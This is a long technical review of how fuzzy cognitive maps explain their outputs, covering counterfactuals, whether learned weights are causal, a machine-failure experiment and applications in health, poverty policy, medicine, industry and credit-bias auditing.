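In an evaluation, CF-BP outperformed eight leading general-purpose methods on the main measures of counterfactual quality. The paper attributes the general methods' weaknesses to their assumption of independent inputs, their instability and the heavy computation they require. Some advantage is unsurprising because CF-BP uses a map's weights and update rule, which methods designed for any model cannot exploit. The paper also describes CF-BP's explanations as causally consistent. They follow the map's arrows, so this consistency is useful only to the extent that the arrows are correct.

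"Smallest" depends on how one measures distance. If the manager can also order a fixed level of maintenance, these three changes all bring failure risk to 0.2:

| Change | Workload | Maintenance | Sum of the changes made | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload only | 0.5625 | set by the crew | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Maintenance only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| Both | 0.863 | 0.382 | 0.297 | 0.211 |

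Changing both gives the smaller straight-line distance, but changing maintenance alone gives the smaller sum of changes. Neither measure includes costs, so the modeller can weight the distance by cost or give the manager several counterfactuals to choose from.

The nearest counterfactual may also be useless. If wear had been 0.25, failure risk would have been 0.2, but nobody can set wear directly. *One counterfactual does not make an explanation* reports a questionnaire on counterfactuals from Bayesian networks. People preferred counterfactuals that changed something they could act on, whether it was the direct cause or came earlier in the chain. For the machine, this favours counterfactuals that change workload or maintenance over those that change wear.

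Someone who wants to understand a result rather than change it may need a different counterfactual. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* distinguishes explanations that keep all the causal laws and vary the starting conditions from explanations that override a law. Cutting the workload keeps all four arrows in the machine map, whereas holding maintenance at a fixed value overrides the arrow from wear to maintenance. If a second machine of the same type has a failure risk of only 0.2 and its crew responds to wear in the usual way, then according to the map its workload must be 0.5625. A manager deciding what to do next can consider either kind of change.

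Anyone can check a counterfactual by running the map with the proposed inputs. This confirms that the result changes, but not that no smaller change would work. Gradient methods can miss the best answer because they only follow the slope from where they start, and sometimes that slope is 0. For example, if the plant holds maintenance at 1, wear is clipped at 0 even at full workload. Small changes to either input then have no effect on failure risk, so the search cannot begin. At full workload, maintenance would have to drop below 0.857 before wear rose above 0.

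Some targets have no counterfactual. With a standard sigmoid, changing the workload can only move the machine's settled failure risk between 0.580 and 0.608, so no workload brings it down to 0.2. A program should report this instead of returning the workload that comes closest, and the modeller should then ask whether the limit comes from the machine or from the choice of function.

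## Do the explanations point to real causes?

A trace or a counterfactual can describe a map's calculation perfectly and still mislead the plant manager, because the map's weights may be wrong. How much we can learn about the machine from a weight depends on how the weight was set.

### What a weight can record

A weight can represent an expert's belief about a cause, the correlation between two variables in the data, or the effect observed when somebody changed the cause. These three can differ even in sign. In the plant's settled records, busier machines have both more wear and more maintenance, so wear and maintenance have a perfect positive correlation, although maintenance reduces wear.

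| What the weight records | How the modeller gets it | Maintenance to wear |
|---|---|---|
| Causal belief | Ask an engineer | -0.7 |
| Correlation | Compare settled records at different workloads | 1 |
| Measured effect | Raise maintenance by 0.1 at the same workload and divide the change in wear by 0.1 | -0.7, if the engineer is right |

All three look the same on a diagram. Panda and Kosko define a weight as the degree to which one concept causes another, but a learned weight doesn't necessarily meet that definition. Nápoles and colleagues call the belief that it does a "causation fallacy". They write that a map without the assumption of causality is just a traditional associative neural network.

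*Fuzzy Distribution Modeling for Synthetic Tabular Data Generation with Causality Preservation* (2026) estimates weights from data but constrains the direction and sign of the arrows to match assumed causes. Other learned arrows are plausible as correlations but may not be causal. In a network that *Smoothing the Landscape* (2026) inferred from the records of heart attack patients, the strongest arrow, at 0.66, runs from an emergency team's use of lidocaine to its use of opioids, but a severe attack could lead the team to give both drugs. The paper says only that most of its arrows are reasonable given known correlations, "if not causality".

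Measured effects also differ in whether they include indirect routes. *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics* (2022) includes them, defining a weight as the effect that an intervention on one neuron would have on another. *Inferring Causality from Time Series data based on Structural Causal Model* (2023) excludes them by using the coefficient from a regression on all the direct causes. For the factory's new motor, which can overheat, workload's direct effect on failure risk is 0.3 and its full effect is 0.656. A report that gives only one of these numbers should label it as direct or full.

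### Faithful to the map, wrong about the machine

One of the maps that fitted the machine's records perfectly had no arrow from maintenance to wear. It had a false arrow of -0.4375 from failure risk to wear instead. At full workload, its trace calculates wear as 0.600 from workload minus 0.156 from failure risk. The total of 0.444 is correct, but in the machine the 0.156 reduction comes from maintenance.

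If the manager wants to reduce failure risk to 0.2, the only way to do so in this map is to cut the workload to 0.5625. Holding maintenance at 0.5 would also work, with no loss of production, but the map misses this option because maintenance has no effect on anything in it. Despite its name, the "total causal effect" that Tyrovolas and colleagues calculate has the same limitation, because it comes only from the map's weights.

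### What would justify a causal reading

The most direct way to test an arrow is to intervene. The plant could choose half of its fully loaded machines at random and hold maintenance at 0.5 on those. The choice has to be random because a crew that chooses for itself gives more maintenance to the most worn machines, which is how the correlation of 1 arose. The original map is right if failure risk falls to 0.200, while the map with the false arrow is right if the risk stays at 0.356.

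When nobody can run an experiment, a modeller can state assumptions and derive causes from them. The usual framework is a structural causal model, in which each variable depends on its direct causes and a random disturbance. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value, as clamping does in a fuzzy cognitive map. Observational data can be enough to find an intervention's effects under suitable assumptions, such as that no unmeasured variable affects two of the measured ones, but the conclusion may be wrong if any of those assumptions is false.

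The method Zhang and Wagner describe in *Generating locally relevant explanations using causal rule discovery* requires that effects add up linearly, that the disturbances are independent and don't follow a bell curve, and that the diagram has no loops. They warn that it may find incorrect causes if the data don't meet these conditions. The machine map has a loop, so it doesn't meet them as it stands.

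Time order helps identify causes, since an effect can't precede its cause. Osoba and Kosko say that some time-lagged correlations suggest causation, while ordinary Hebbian learning tends to create false links between any concepts that occur together. But a lag isn't proof, because a hidden cause may affect one variable today and another tomorrow, and the first will then seem to cause the second. *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems* (2026) lists hidden causes among four ways standard time-series methods go wrong.

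### Measuring information flow

Tyrovolas and colleagues tried to derive a map's causal arrows from data alone. They used a measure of information flow that one of them, Liang, had developed with Kleeman. It is based on entropy, a measure of how uncertain a variable's value is. *An overview of the quantitative causality analysis and causal graph reconstruction* (2021) defines the information flow from one variable to another as the amount of entropy the first contributes to the second per unit of time. The flow is zero if the first variable has no effect on how the second changes.

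Calculating the exact flow requires the system's equations. Researchers who have only two time series, X1 and X2, use an estimate:

T(2→1) = (C11 × C12 × C2,d1 - C12² × C1,d1) / (C11² × C22 - C11 × C12²)

C11 and C22 are the variances of the two series, and C12 is their covariance, which measures how much they vary together. C1,d1 and C2,d1 are the covariances of X1 and X2 with the change in X1 from one record to the next.

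The formula equals C12 / C11 times the coefficient of X2 in a linear regression that predicts the change in X1 from the present values of both series. Correlation alone therefore doesn't produce a flow, because X2 must also help to predict how X1 will change. But the estimate can miss a real cause. If a crew adjusts maintenance so skilfully that the little variation left in wear is uncorrelated with maintenance, C12 is 0 and so is the estimated flow from maintenance to wear.

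Before using the method on a machine, Tyrovolas and colleagues tested a version that handles many variables on three artificial series, in which the third drives the other two. With 10,000 samples, it found only the two real flows, of about 0.20 and 0.06. It also found the right arrows after they reduced every value to 0 or 1.

The data in this test included the common cause. If the third series had not been recorded, the two-variable formula would give flows of about 0.025 and 0.009 between the other two, which don't affect each other. With 10,000 samples, both flows would be statistically significant, so the map would gain two false arrows.

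### The machine-failure experiment

The main test used Matzka's 10,000 synthetic records of an industrial machine. Each record gives the product's quality, the air and process temperatures, the rotational speed, the torque (turning force), the tool wear, and whether the machine failed. The failures follow rules listed in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AI4I 2020 Predictive Maintenance Dataset* (2020), so researchers can check whether an explanation gives the right cause.

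Tyrovolas and colleagues calculated the information flow between every pair of variables and ruled out every arrow without a significant flow. They then fitted the remaining nine weights with particle swarm optimization. The information flow determined only which arrows could exist, and the weights came from fitting the data, so the weights aren't measured effects.

To explain a failure, the researchers ran the map until it settled and took the input with the largest final activation value as the cause. They counted only failures that the map had detected. For a power failure, either torque or speed was a correct answer. The table gives the success rates for the constrained map, for a map with the same update rule and learning method but every arrow allowed, and for a long-term cognitive network:

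| Failure type | Rule in the data | Cases | Constrained map | Every arrow allowed | Long-term network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wear | Tool fails after 200 to 240 minutes of use | 51 | 98.3% | 38.4% | 31.4% |
| Heat | Temperatures too close together and speed too low | 115 | 97.8% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Power | Torque × speed below 3,500 or above 9,000 watts | 95 | 58.4% | 86.5% | 83.2% |
| Overstrain | Tool wear × torque above a limit set by quality | 98 | 95.4% | 96.7% | 82.3% |

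Averaged over the four types, the constrained map named the right cause in 87.5% of detected failures, the best result of all the maps tested:

| Map | Accuracy in detecting failures | Right cause named |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained by information flow | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Best of 91 randomly generated maps | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Every arrow allowed | 85.1% | 76.7% |
| Long-term cognitive network | 95.2% | 74.3% |
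| Fully connected classifier, multiclass version | 93.5% | 58.1% |
| Correlation coefficients as weights | 81.0% | 50.5% |
| Fully connected classifier, binary version | 94.2% | 38.7% |

In an eighth map, every input ended at 0.5, so it couldn't name a cause at all.

The fairest comparison is with the map that allowed every arrow, because the two maps differ mainly in the constraint. By the published averages, the constraint raised the explanation score by 10.8 percentage points. However, the four rates for the unconstrained map average 78.5%, not the published 76.7%, which would make the gain 9.0 points. All of the improvement came from tool wear and heat failures, while explanations of power failures became much worse.

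The average also gives the 51 tool wear failures as much influence as the 115 heat failures. If every map detected all types equally well, weighting by the number of cases would give 86.8% for the constrained map, 86.3% for the best random map and 84.3% for the map with every arrow, so the constrained map's advantage over the best random map would almost disappear.

### Did the constraint find the real causes?

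Because the data follow written rules, we can compare the nine arrows with them:

| Arrow | In the rules? |
|---|---|
| Quality to tool wear | Yes |
| Air temperature to process temperature | Yes |
| Air temperature to failure | Yes |
| Process temperature to failure | Yes |
| Tool wear to failure | Yes |
| Failure to tool wear | Only if a new tool follows a failure |
| Air temperature to tool wear | No |
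| Speed to tool wear | No |
| Torque to tool wear | No |

Three real arrows are missing, from quality, speed and torque to failure. In the rules, speed and torque help to cause failures directly, and tool wear grows by 2, 3 or 5 minutes per product, depending only on the product's quality. Tyrovolas and colleagues instead present it as a discovery that speed and torque affect failure only through tool wear.

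The formula missed torque because it looks for effects on the next record. The two temperatures drift and tool wear accumulates, so those columns do form time series. Torque is a new random number in each record and affects failure in the same record. If nothing carries over between records, the covariance of torque with the change in failure is -C12, and the covariance of failure with its own change is -C11. The top of the fraction becomes

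C11 × C12 × (-C12) - C12² × (-C11) = 0

The estimated flow is therefore zero no matter how strongly torque affects failure, and the terms cancel in the same way in the version for many variables. In a real factory, torque probably depends on its value a moment earlier, so the method might do better there.

The estimate also assumes linear relationships, but the relationship here is nonlinear, since a power failure occurs when a product is either too low or too high. *Quantitative causality analysis with coarsely sampled time series* (2023) argues that the formula has performed well on highly nonlinear systems, but finds that its bias grew for one of them as the time between samples increased. *Quantitative causality, causality-guided scientific discovery, and causal machine learning* (2024) stresses that the formula is only an estimator and cannot replace the exact definition.

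The explanations gave the right cause for 58% of power failures, even though the map has no arrow from torque or speed to failure. This was possible because the researchers ranked the inputs by their final values. Quality, air temperature, speed and torque have no incoming arrows in this map, so under the quasi-nonlinear rule each ends at its starting value multiplied by 1 - φ, whatever the weights are. The ranking of these four inputs therefore depends only on which scaled sensor reading was highest. When torque is given as the cause, it means that the torque reading was high, which might or might not have caused the failure.

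This also helps explain how the best of 91 randomly generated maps scored 83.5%. A map can do well on this test without having the right arrows, and guessing at random among the six inputs would already be right for a third of power failures. A stricter test would change the torque in each record, rerun the map and check whether its prediction changes. For the constrained map, that would show whether torque affects its prediction at all.

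As further support, Tyrovolas and colleagues note that tool wear has the most arrows in their map and also ranked as the most important input in seven of nine other machine-learning models. Those rankings came from removing inputs and retraining, so they show only that tool wear is useful for prediction.

### Does a better explanation cost accuracy?

The constrained map was 13 percentage points less accurate than the long-term cognitive network. Allowing every arrow raised its accuracy by only 2.8 points, to 85.1%, so most of the gap comes from other differences between the models. The map built from correlation coefficients was poor at both accuracy and explanation, so less accurate maps did not always explain better.

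The thirteen-point difference in accuracy matters more in practice than it sounds. The researchers balanced the data by adding artificial failures and removing some records. Judging by the published accuracy and kappa scores (kappa corrects accuracy for chance agreement), about half of the test records were failures, compared with only about 350 of the 10,000 records in the original data. At the original failure rate, if each model is equally accurate on failures and on healthy machines, the constrained map would raise about six false alarms for every failure it catches, and the long-term network about 1.4.

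The paper adds accuracy to explanation success and ranks the constrained map first, with 1.697 against 1.694 for the long-term network. This is practically a tie, and the sum gives the two measures equal weight, which would not suit a plant where a missed failure could injure someone.

Other evidence suggests that causal constraints can be imposed without losing much accuracy. Zhang and Wagner use causal discovery to find every chain of causes that leads to an outcome, then build a separate set of fuzzy rules for each chain. For a given case, the system favours the chain that best matches the inputs and has strong causal weights. For a patient with flu, for example, the explanation of the fever includes flu and leaves out COVID-19. On several real datasets, the system predicted about as well as rules based on correlation.

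A causal map must still predict worse in some cases. If the plant has no wear sensor, the amount of maintenance predicts failure risk very well in ordinary records, because crews work most on worn machines. A map with a positive arrow from maintenance to failure risk would be accurate, but a manager who acted on it to reduce that risk would cut maintenance.

Tyrovolas and colleagues argue that a map built on false correlations will fail when conditions change and those correlations break down. Their experiment couldn't show this, because the training and test records came from the same machine working in the same way. Researchers could test it by training each map on Matzka's data, changing how the simulated plant chooses its torque or replaces its tools, and measuring accuracy again.

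### Replications and rival methods

Tyrovolas's doctoral thesis, *Advanced Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence based on Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2025), reports that the constrained maps also outperformed classic maps and recent variants on real industrial data. This partly answers the objection that the first test used a single synthetic dataset, but it isn't an independent replication. Scoring explanations is also harder on real data, because someone first has to establish why each machine failed.

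Other methods could supply the constraints. PCMCI, for example, tests whether one variable's past still helps to predict another variable after allowing for the known causes of both. *Discovering contemporaneous and lagged causal relations in autocorrelated nonlinear time series datasets* (2020) introduced an extension, PCMCI+, that also looks for effects within the same time step. Torque and failure are linked within a record in Matzka's data, so PCMCI+ is a natural candidate for it. Time order can't show the direction of such a link, but an engineer can often identify it.

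PCMCI has weaknesses too. Its results can depend on the confidence level and the type of statistical test, as *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) points out. That paper's method separates the joint effect of two causes from the effect of each alone. This matters for power failures, since a high torque is harmless if the speed is low enough. To use such a finding in a classic map, the modeller would have to calculate the power first and add two concepts, "power too low" and "power too high".

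### Letting experts check the arrows

An engineer who knows the machine's power limits would notice at once that the constrained map has no arrow from torque or speed to failure, and could restore both arrows in a minute. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* warns that maps built without experts can omit key causal links, as this one does.

Tyrovolas and colleagues wanted to remove the need for experts, partly because checking every arrow in a large map is impractical. They criticise an earlier method by Yosef and colleagues, which uses experts' rules to decide which similarities in the data are causal. They argue that experts can accept a false correlation that seems reasonable, or miss a real cause that nobody knows about.

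Their own map supports the first point. Most engineers would probably approve its arrow from torque to tool wear, because heavy loads wear out real tools, but the arrow is false in Matzka's data. Plausibility checks catch absurd mistakes but miss false arrows that fit common beliefs.

If every engineer at the plant believes that maintenance reduces wear, they will all approve the weight of -0.7, and nobody will look for the dust. A learning algorithm might reveal the problem by repeatedly fitting a positive weight where the experts expect a negative one. The engineers should investigate before they override that weight, although it could also be positive because crews work most on worn machines.

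Only an intervention can separate those two explanations with confidence. The engineers can't run an experiment for every arrow, so they should start with those that could change a decision. The arrow from maintenance to wear is one, because the manager's decision to pay for more maintenance depends on its sign. A trial on a few randomly chosen machines would show which engineer's map is closer to the truth, and the engineers could then record that this weight comes from an experiment.

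## How have the explanations been used in practice?

The plant could test its most important arrow on a few machines, but people who map poverty, heart disease or credit decisions can rarely run such a test. Some of them want a map to help a group state and compare its beliefs. Others want one to help them choose between actions, or justify or check a single prediction. A map can record people's beliefs well even if those beliefs are wrong, but that isn't enough for choosing a policy or checking a diagnosis.

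| Case | Concepts | Source of the weights | Purpose | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short birth intervals in Nigeria | Vary across 52 maps | More than 400 residents | Comparing beliefs | Materials for home visits |
| Rural poverty in India | 24 | 174 experts and programme staff | Choosing between actions | None |
| Heart disease | 14 | Correlations in patient records | Checking a diagnosis | Benchmark only |
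| Artificial patient records | Several per medical feature | Overlap between ranges of values | Checking generated data | Benchmark only |
| Credit applications | 20 | Associations between features | Checking a prediction | Benchmark only |

### Helping groups compare their beliefs

The earlier account of mapping sessions drew on 25 health projects, most of which used maps in this way. Sarmiento, Cockcroft and colleagues (2024) write in *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making* that they used maps to share views of how change could happen, "not as predictive models".

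In Bauchi, in northern Nigeria, researchers studied the causes of *kunika*, the local term for short intervals between births. More than 400 residents drew 52 maps of what causes short intervals and what protects against them. Drawing both kinds of map brought up more causes that people could act on, but it took a long time and tired the participants. *Causes of short birth interval (kunika) in Bauchi State, Nigeria* describes such maps as structures of shared beliefs in everyday language. The team and the community used the maps to design materials for home visits to pregnant women and their husbands.

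For this purpose, the maps only had to represent local beliefs accurately, because a visitor who knows what a family believes about birth spacing can discuss that belief even if it is false. Only a trial could show whether the causes on the maps shorten the intervals between births.

Maps can also prepare two groups for a discussion. For *HIV-sensitive social protection for unemployed and out-of-school young women in Botswana*, researchers ran separate mapping workshops in five districts for young women and for government programme officers. They asked what kept women from benefiting from the programmes, then brought the two groups together to discuss improvements. *Four analysis moments for fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research* (Sarmiento, Dion and colleagues, 2024) describes maps as a shared language that helps such groups agree on what to do next. In another Botswana project,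 68 people drew 12 maps of the causes of violence against young women, and researchers used the maps to update a docudrama.

Researchers on a dengue project in Mexico built their maps from questionnaires instead of workshops, using 6,185 respondents from a randomised trial of a prevention campaign. Each map had seven concepts, which led from knowledge (for example, recognising a mosquito larva) through attitudes, intentions and discussion to action, such as joining neighbours to clear breeding sites. The researchers calculated the weights from odds ratios. The total influence along the chain was 1.92 in communities that had the campaign and 0.88 in the others, where one link was negative.

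Because communities were randomly assigned to get the campaign or not, the difference between the maps is reasonable evidence that the campaign changed how these steps are related. It's weaker evidence that any single arrow shows cause and effect. Within each group, people who discuss dengue may be more likely to act because they already cared about it, even if discussion has no effect.

### Choosing between poverty programmes

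For *Evaluating poverty alleviation strategies in a developing country*, Singh and Chudasama collected 160 maps from 174 people connected with a national programme in India that organises poor households into self-help groups. World Bank experts, the programme's national staff and state monitoring experts drew the first 37 maps in open sessions. The researchers turned these into a list of 95 concepts in 22 categories, and the remaining participants could weight, extend or cut the list. Participants rated each arrow from 1 to 10, and the researchers marked each arrow as positive or negative and averaged the maps. The combined map has 24 concepts and 51 arrows, all positive.

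The researchers then compared six policies by starting some concepts at 1 and the rest at 0. They used a sigmoid and the version of the update rule that adds each concept's previous value to the sum. The table shows final values for four of the concepts, and an asterisk marks those that started at 1.

| Concept | Micro-finance | Capabilities and social security | Market-based | Good governance | Mixed, with entrepreneurship | Mixed, with diverse livelihoods |
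|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good governance | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.837* | 0.659* | 0.659* |
| Entrepreneurship | 0.908 | 0.952 | 0.905* | 0.908 | 0.953* | 0.953 |
| Value added by collectives | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913* | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| People coming out of poverty | 0.999 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 | 1 |

Singh and Chudasama conclude that the approaches complement each other, and that the market-based one seems to work less well than the other three single approaches. The last row doesn't support that ranking, because the market-based policy ends at 0.999, as do micro-finance and good governance, and all six policies end within about 0.001 of each other.

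The outcome is so high because the weights on its incoming arrows add up to 8.25, which brings a standard sigmoid almost to 1 under any policy. It would probably be just as high with no policy. In the market-based run, the only lasting input is market linkages, which raises the "livelihood diversification" concept from 0.987 to 0.994. Without that increase, the outcome would still be about 0.999.

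The starting values cause a second problem. Eight concepts have no causes in the map and kept the values they started with. The others ended at values that didn't depend on their own starting values, as happens in the machine map without clamping. The two mixed policies differ only in whether entrepreneurship or livelihood diversification starts at 1. Both have causes, so the two runs end in the same state.

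This also affects the paper's advice. The formula brings any concept that has nothing acting on it to 0.659. Good governance ends at that value in five of the six runs, but the researchers read this as a sign that it still needs considerable effort. The programme's support structure has a cause in the map, so its starting value could not have mattered. When the researchers started it at 1 and saw no difference, they took this as evidence that a programme has to be able to survive without outside support.

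The 160 maps are still a valuable record of what experienced people believe. Clamping the chosen concepts and comparing the outcome's input sums before the sigmoid compresses them would show which policy those beliefs favour. Singh and Chudasama recommend randomised trials of each approach to measure the real effects. They do not report any decision the programme made based on the map.

Energy researchers have asked similar questions. Karatzinis and Boutalis describe a study of wind power in Iran that built scenarios from economic stagnation, government support, sanctions and political instability. Readers should check such scenarios for the same problems, since the map of European freshwater resources also reached a single final state from every starting point.

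### Diagnosis and treatment

*Fuzzy Cognitive Map Applications in Medicine over the Last Two Decades* (2024) reviews 42 papers whose maps are at very different stages of development. Papageorgiou's tool for suggesting antibiotics for uncomplicated urinary tract infections was tested on 38 patient cases. A system for choosing between a Caesarean section and a natural delivery was only a design, with no simulations or patient data.

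To diagnose coronary artery disease, Feleki and colleagues combined a map with a neural network that processes heart scans. The system was right in 83% of cases. It explains a diagnosis by highlighting regions of the scan, showing the map's weights, and generating text with a language model. A doctor should check the text against the weights, because a language model can produce a convincing reason that played no part in the calculation.

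Zakaria (2026), in *A human-centric fuzzy decision support system for medical diagnosis*, proposes a way for physicians to correct a map while it learns. After each learning step, the program moves every weight the physician has reviewed part of the way towards the physician's value:

new weight = (1 - α) × learned weight + α × physician's weight

In an example with three concepts, high blood pressure acts on chest pain (0.3) and heart disease (0.4), and chest pain acts on heart disease (0.6). A physician thinks the last weight should be 0.8. With α = 0.3, the updated weight is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66. This keeps one person's correction from completely overriding the data, but a physician who is right gets only part of the correction at each step.

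Zakaria reports that changing the weight raises the patient's heart disease value from 0.66 to 0.69, but these figures come from different steps, and the second figure contains an arithmetic mistake. Calculated correctly, the value at the second step is 0.631 with the old weight and 0.639 with the new one.

A bigger problem is that every patient gets a positive diagnosis if the run continues until it settles, as the method requires. The run doesn't hold blood pressure and chest pain at the patient's own values, and after three steps every patient has a heart disease value of 0.635, which is above the example's threshold of 0.60.

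The larger tests avoid this by clamping the patient's data. One uses records of 303 heart patients and a map in which 13 risk concepts each have an arrow to the diagnosis, which also has an arrow to itself. A doctor can read such a map easily, since each risk contributes its activation value times its weight. But no arrows connect the risks, so the map is little more than a logistic regression (the standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes) with one feedback term.

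No physician took part in these tests. The "expert" weights are correlations between each risk and the diagnosis in the training records, and Zakaria acknowledges that they are no substitute for asking physicians. The tests therefore measure the effect of pulling learned weights towards correlations. They also include an interpretability score, the share of arrows whose sign matches the starting weights. The starting weights are all positive, so any map with only positive weights gets a perfect score, whether or not a doctor can understand it.

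### Artificial patient records

Hospitals often can't share patient records, so researchers generate artificial ones with similar statistics. In *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis do this with a map whose concepts are states of medical features, such as "high blood pressure".

The method first groups the records of patients with and without the disease separately, and uses the centre of each group to define fuzzy sets such as "low" and "high" for each feature. The weight between two states depends on where their fuzzy sets overlap on a common scale from 0 to 1. To create a patient, the program starts the map from random activation values and runs it until the values settle. It then finds the most active state of each feature and draws a number from that state's range.

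The researchers trained classifiers on the artificial records and tested them on real patients. The table compares the map with TVAE, a neural network generator. The F1-score combines the share of ill patients a classifier finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct.

| Dataset | Real patients in the test, approx. | Accuracy, map | Accuracy, TVAE | F1-score, map | F1-score, TVAE |
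|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 154 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| South African heart disease | 92 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Statlog heart disease | 54 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The accuracy differences are at most one or two patients, and TVAE has the better F1-score on every dataset. The map is better on privacy because the records it generates are further from those of real patients. A third generator, CTGAN, is better still on privacy but produces less useful records. The map also runs on an ordinary processor, so a hospital doesn't need specialised hardware to use it.

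The paper's claim that the map adds an explicit causal structure is harder to accept. The overlap between "high blood pressure" and "high cholesterol" is the same in both directions, so it can't show which causes which.

The map may not add much variety among the patients either. If it has a unique fixed point, as most maps with a standard sigmoid do, patients within a group differ only because of the random draw at the end. Counting the distinct end states would show whether this is the case.

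Vasilakakis and Iakovidis suggest that clinicians could remove false arrows, fix the sign of known risk factors and reject implausible patients. These would be good uses of a readable map, but no clinician tried any of them in the paper's evaluation.

### Fault diagnosis and process control

In industry, a map's output often determines the action directly. Many factories use simple controllers that hold a quantity such as temperature at a target. Karatzinis and Boutalis describe a supervisory map that sets the targets for such controllers in a chemical process, during both normal and critical operation. Engineers need an explanation when they design the map or after something has gone wrong, but operators don't need one each time a target changes.

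Maps are also easiest to test in control applications, because engineers can measure the result immediately. In one study of electric motors, a scheme that switched between several map-based models followed its target more closely than a conventional controller and gave smoother control signals. This is good evidence that the controller works, but not that each weight in its maps is correct.

Fault diagnosis comes closer to explaining a single prediction. One system detects early short circuits in wind turbine generators by combining several map-based classifiers. It distinguished normal operation from six kinds of fault without error. The classifiers' weights are functions instead of single numbers, so a technician can't read the strength of an influence from an arrow. The system can identify which fault is present, but finding out why it developed is a separate task.

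Another system predicts faults from real industrial data and shows the reasoning behind each warning. Engineers can test that reasoning only if they know the true cause of each fault, as the researchers did in the machine-failure experiment.

Some maps only help engineers decide which variables to investigate. A study of a drinks factory used one to find the variables that most affect carbonation, including filler pressure and drink temperature. A wrong answer does little harm, because the factory can adjust one variable and measure the next batch.

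### Looking for hidden bias in data

A bank that never looks at applicants' ethnicity can still discriminate by using their address, if people of different ethnicities live in different areas. This is called implicit bias, and in *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, Grau and colleagues use a map to look for it in data on 1,000 German credit applications.

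In one study, researchers first trained a classifier to separate good credit risks from bad ones, and used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to a decision. They then built a map with one concept for each of the 20 features. Each weight is the unsigned strength of association between two features. Age, for example, has an association of 0.37 with length of employment, 0.27 with length of residence and 0.21 with housing. The researchers used one applicant's SHAP values as the starting values and ran the map with the quasi-nonlinear rule.

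For an applicant classified as a bad risk, age had the smallest SHAP value of all the features. In the map, the features associated with age gave it a moderate activation value. The researchers conclude that a low SHAP value for a protected feature doesn't rule out bias. They are right, because a classifier that relies on length of employment may treat young people differently without using their age.

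The same pattern appears in the Adult dataset of census records, where sex has one of the lowest SHAP values but the second-highest value in the map. Sex is most strongly associated (0.65) with a feature called "relationship", whose categories include "husband" and "wife" and so often reveal a person's sex.

However, the activation function that Grau and colleagues use makes most of the map's values rise, so the rise in the protected features' values, which they cite as evidence of bias, should be interpreted carefully. The SHAP values at the start are small, and at every step the function rescales the computed values so that their squares add up to 1.

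If each feature were associated only with itself, with an association of 1, there would be no implicit bias. But if the squares of the starting values added up to 0.0225, the map would still multiply every value by about 5.5 at φ = 0.8, and age would go from 0.01 to 0.055. A protected feature's rank among the other features, which the researchers also report, is therefore more informative than its rise.

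Even the rank describes the dataset more than the applicant. At φ = 1, the final state normally depends only on the associations, and at φ = 0.8 they still have most of the influence. The map also has no concept for the credit decision, so it can show that age is linked to features the classifier uses, but not that the classifier treated anyone unfairly. To check for unfair treatment, an auditor could compare decisions on applicants of different ages who are equally likely to repay.

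The result also depends on how the researchers group the values of a numerical feature such as age. When they used a clustering algorithm to form the groups, they found more bias concerning age than gender, whereas two earlier studies found the opposite. The researchers warn that a dishonest decision maker could pick whichever method gives the more convenient answer. An auditor should therefore choose the method before seeing the results, or report the results of several methods.

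### What the software lets people see and change

Many groups begin without software. In *What Made the COVID-19 Pandemic Experience Worse in Communities in Northern Nigeria*, the researchers photographed each group's whiteboard and made the digital map from the photograph. Mental Modeler is a common next step. According to *Mapping the perceived impacts of a social innovation program on women's agency*, it is a free online tool that draws the map and computes how strongly the variables affect each other. CIETmap, which Sarmiento and colleagues use, can combine several maps and add up influences along indirect paths. FCM Expert offers learning algorithms, what-if scenarios and classification. FCMpy gives users the most control, including over the words experts use and the strength of an intervention, but they have to write Python code. Whichever program they use, people who publish a map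 should include the update rule, the activation function and the starting values along with the weights. Singh and Chudasama included all of these, so readers can trace the 0.659 in their results to the formula.

### Tests with users and against outcomes

In the studies that asked, participants reported good experiences with mapping. In Ghana, 181 adolescent girls drew 20 maps about diet to help design a video, and participants interviewed six months later described the sessions as empowering. Inuit women in northern Quebec were pleased to see their knowledge in a concrete form. These answers are about the experience of making a map, which may have little to do with how well someone else understands it.

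*Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023) uses fuzzy cognitive maps to measure trust. Medical experts rate in words how satisfied they are with an AI system's explanations and how strongly different aspects of satisfaction affect each other. The researchers turn each expert's answers into a map of that expert's view. They use this approach partly because trust develops as people use a system, which a single questionnaire can miss. The same method could measure doctors' trust in a fuzzy cognitive map, but high trust is only desirable if the map is trustworthy.

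Researchers check predictions against outcomes more often than they check explanations. One hospital study used a map to choose the inputs for a neural network, which then predicted with about 80% accuracy how long patients with a chronic lung disease would stay. Other checks compare a map only with another opinion. A map of familial breast cancer risk matched the results of an established risk model for 38 of 40 women, but this doesn't show how many of them developed cancer. Singh and Chudasama treat their results as robust partly because they largely match the concepts participants had rated as most important, but the same participants had supplied the weights.

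None of these studies compared people's decisions with and without a map's explanation. For diagnosis, researchers could give doctors the same cases with and without the explanations, include some that the map gets wrong, and count how often the explanations help doctors notice the errors. For policy, they could publish a map's prediction before a programme starts, along with the result that would count against it, and check the prediction a few years later.
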